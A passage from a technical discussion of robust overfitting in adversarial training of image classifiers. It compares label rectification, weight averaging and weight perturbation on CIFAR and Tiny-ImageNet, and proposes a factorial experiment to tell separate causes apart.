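The general share $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 as the averaged network becomes more reliable. The term in parentheses reduces that network's share for an image if the network ranks a wrong class first.

Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the averaged network gives an image of a cat the probabilities (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) for cat, dog and truck. Dog leads cat by 0.2, so $\lambda_i$ falls to 0.6. The new label is (0.58, 0.30, 0.12), which makes cat the most likely class. ADR uses this label both to compute the attack and to update the weights.

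Used alone, ADR reduces the late rise in robust test error under AutoAttack from 5.62 to 3.20 points on CIFAR-10 and from 5.29 to 2.64 on CIFAR-100. On both datasets, the final model is worse than the early-stopped baseline. On Tiny-ImageNet, the rise falls from 2.20 to 0.63 points, and the final model beats the early-stopped baseline by 0.77 points.

The combination experiments compare only early-stopped checkpoints. The table shows how far each method lowers robust error under AutoAttack relative to the early-stopped baseline, in points:

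| Dataset and network | Averaging | ADR | Averaging and ADR | Averaging and AWP | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.12 | 1.57 | 2.04 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 1.85 | 1.13 | 1.98 | 2.89 | 3.14 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.32 | 1.92 | 2.56 | 2.41 | 3.55 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 1.77 | 0.90 | 2.01 | 2.28 | 3.15 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.24 | 1.40 | 2.17 | 1.52 | 2.06 |
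| Tiny-ImageNet, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 2.01 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 2.57 |

In the first row, averaging and ADR together gain 2.04 points, less than the 2.69-point sum of their separate gains. All three methods together gain 2.37 points, compared with a sum of 3.48. The joint gain is smaller than the sum in all twelve such comparisons in the table, two per row, and averages about 77% of it.

Averaging and ADR partly overlap by design. ADR takes its labels from the averaged network, and Wu and colleagues tested that same network to get their results for averaging with ADR. They also tested adding AWP, but they did not report AWP without averaging, so its separate effect remains unknown.

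Error counts can also make independent effects appear to overlap. Suppose a network misclassifies an attacked image because the correct logit is 1 too low, and each of two unrelated remedies raises it by slightly more than 1. Either remedy corrects the image, so adding the other doesn't reduce the error count further. If the logit is 2 too low, neither remedy works alone but both together do, so the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains. Measuring logit margins as well as errors would show whether the remedies interfere with each other.

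These results also can't show how many causes the late rise has, because early stopping had already removed the rise. They show that the methods' effects on the remaining error partly overlap.

### The case for several causes

The best evidence for additive effects comes from a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. Weight averaging and AWP together gain 2.28 points and ADR alone gains 0.90, for a sum of 3.18, while combining all three gains 3.15. This is one of twelve comparisons, and it uses error at the best checkpoint, but it shows that label smoothing can sometimes keep nearly all of its benefit when weight smoothing is already in use.

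Some remedies work better together. Rebuffi and colleagues found that CutMix improved the best checkpoint only when combined with weight averaging. This would not happen if both methods only slowed the same process. The two methods seem to have different effects, though these need not correspond to two causes of overfitting.

The conflicting experiments on removing training examples also seem to suggest different causes. Small-loss examples and the hardest images could be causing separate parts of the late rise in robust test error, or the network could be memorizing images of many difficulty levels by the same process. Existing experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

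The variation across datasets and settings is harder to dismiss as evidence of several causes. In Hameed and Buesser's runs, small-loss weight perturbation leaves a late rise of 0.47 points on CIFAR-10 but 2.40 on SVHN. Wu and colleagues found that the best temperature and label blend for ADR also vary by dataset. A second cause that matters mainly on SVHN would explain the difference in the late rise, but so would a single cause that starts earlier there, since the SVHN runs also used a different learning rate and no augmentation.

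None of this evidence depends on the remedies' gains being small. Better evidence for several causes would be remedies that remove different parts of the late rise in robust test error and whose benefits add up when combined.

### Scarce data and side effects

Scarce data is a simpler explanation for why a remedy can prevent overfitting and still lower robust test error only slightly. Even without harmful memorization, a network may run out of useful patterns to learn from 50,000 images. That would explain why adding generated images lowers the error much more than remedies that remove almost as much of its rise late in training.

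A shortage of network capacity is a less convincing explanation. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes two networks whose outputs can't change faster than their inputs, trained on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without augmentation. One reached almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the training images for perturbations of size 1, meaning that for almost every image, provably no change of that size could alter the network's correct answer. Both networks did much worse on test images at every perturbation size. They had enough capacity to fit the available images robustly, though a much larger dataset might require larger networks.

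That experiment can't separate scarce data from overfitting, because overfitting also produces a perfect fit with poor test results. Results from combining the remedies with extra data are more informative. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained with averaging, AWP and ADR had a robust error of 71.5% under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues list the same error for a similar network trained without ADR on an extra million generated images. Using both ADR and the generated images lowered the error only to 70.4%. The training recipes differed, so the comparison is rough, but the remedies and the extra data seem to provide much of the same benefit.

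Side effects can also hide the benefit of preventing overfitting. The clearest case is loss scaling, which Yu, Han and colleagues tested. The network trained with it had very high error under AutoAttack because it was sensitive to rescaled logits, not because a cause of overfitting remained untreated.

Milder remedies often raise clean error, and Hameed and Buesser tested a way to avoid this. During each PGD attack, they saved the altered image as soon as the network misclassified it. They then trained on both this weaker adversarial example and the finished one, which required only one extra forward pass. Added to temporal ensembling and weight perturbation, this method lowered final clean error on CIFAR-10 from 19.3% to 16.3%. Robust error under AutoAttack barely changed, from 49.5% to 49.7%.

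If the higher clean error had been hiding a large gain in robustness, reducing clean error should have lowered robust error too. Using clean images in place of the weaker adversarial examples cut clean error further, to 11.5%, but raised robust error to 53.2%. Side effects can therefore explain why some remedies fail, but the loss of clean accuracy doesn't seem to explain why the better ones gain only about two points.

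### A factorial experiment

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several treatments, could settle much of this question. It would train the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without each of tuned self-distillation, small-loss weight perturbation and 500,000 generated images. These three treatments give eight combinations, or 40 runs with five random starts for each. All runs should have the same number of training steps and the same learning-rate schedule. Researchers should tune each treatment alone and keep its settings unchanged in every combination, so that no treatment is made weaker when combined with another.

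They would choose the best checkpoint on held-out images and test both that checkpoint and the final model with AutoAttack. They should then analyse the late rise separately from the error at the best checkpoint. If $L_{00}$ is the late rise with neither remedy, $L_{10}$ and $L_{01}$ the rises with one remedy each, and $L_{11}$ the rise with both, the overlap between the remedies is

$$I = L_{00} - L_{10} - L_{01} + L_{11}.$$

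In the 6-point example, $I$ is 0 with additive causes, about 4 with one shared process, and 6 with jointly necessary causes. The CIFAR-10 results from Hameed and Buesser give $I$ = 5.40 − 1.04 − 0.47 + 0.21 = 4.1 points. The spread they report suggests a standard error of about 0.4, so five runs per combination are enough to distinguish this result from zero. The main weakness of their comparison is its unequal settings, which repeating it with equal settings would fix.

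The runs with generated images would test whether the remedies do anything besides prevent the late rise in robust error, because with that much data almost no rise remains. If self-distillation or weight perturbation still lowered robust error by the same amount, most of its gain beyond early stopping would have to come from something other than preventing the rise.

Testing weaker versions of the remedies would also help, because two remedies that each remove nearly all of the rise in robust test error leave little for their combination to remove. Suppose each weak version alone removes 2 points of a 6-point rise. If their effects add, the combination would leave 2 points. If both instead act on the same process and each lets two thirds of it through, the combination would leave four ninths of the rise, or about 2.7 points. Detecting that 0.7-point difference reliably would take about 20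 runs per combination. Even then, partly blocking two causes that are both needed to produce the rise could give the same numbers as partly blocking one process.

Researchers would have to add causes as well as remove them to separate those possibilities. They could start with the large generated dataset, where the late rise is absent, and try to bring it back by giving some images permanently wrong labels or by repeating a small set of correctly labelled hard images until the network memorizes them. If the rise returned only when both changes were made together, it would require both causes. If each change produced a rise on its own, researchers could then test which remedies prevent each rise. If self-distillation prevented only the rise from wrong labels, and weight perturbation prevented only the rise from repeated images, that would be good evidence that the causes are separate and need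 different remedies. If each remedy prevented both rises, its success on ordinary CIFAR-10 would not show which cause produced the rise there.
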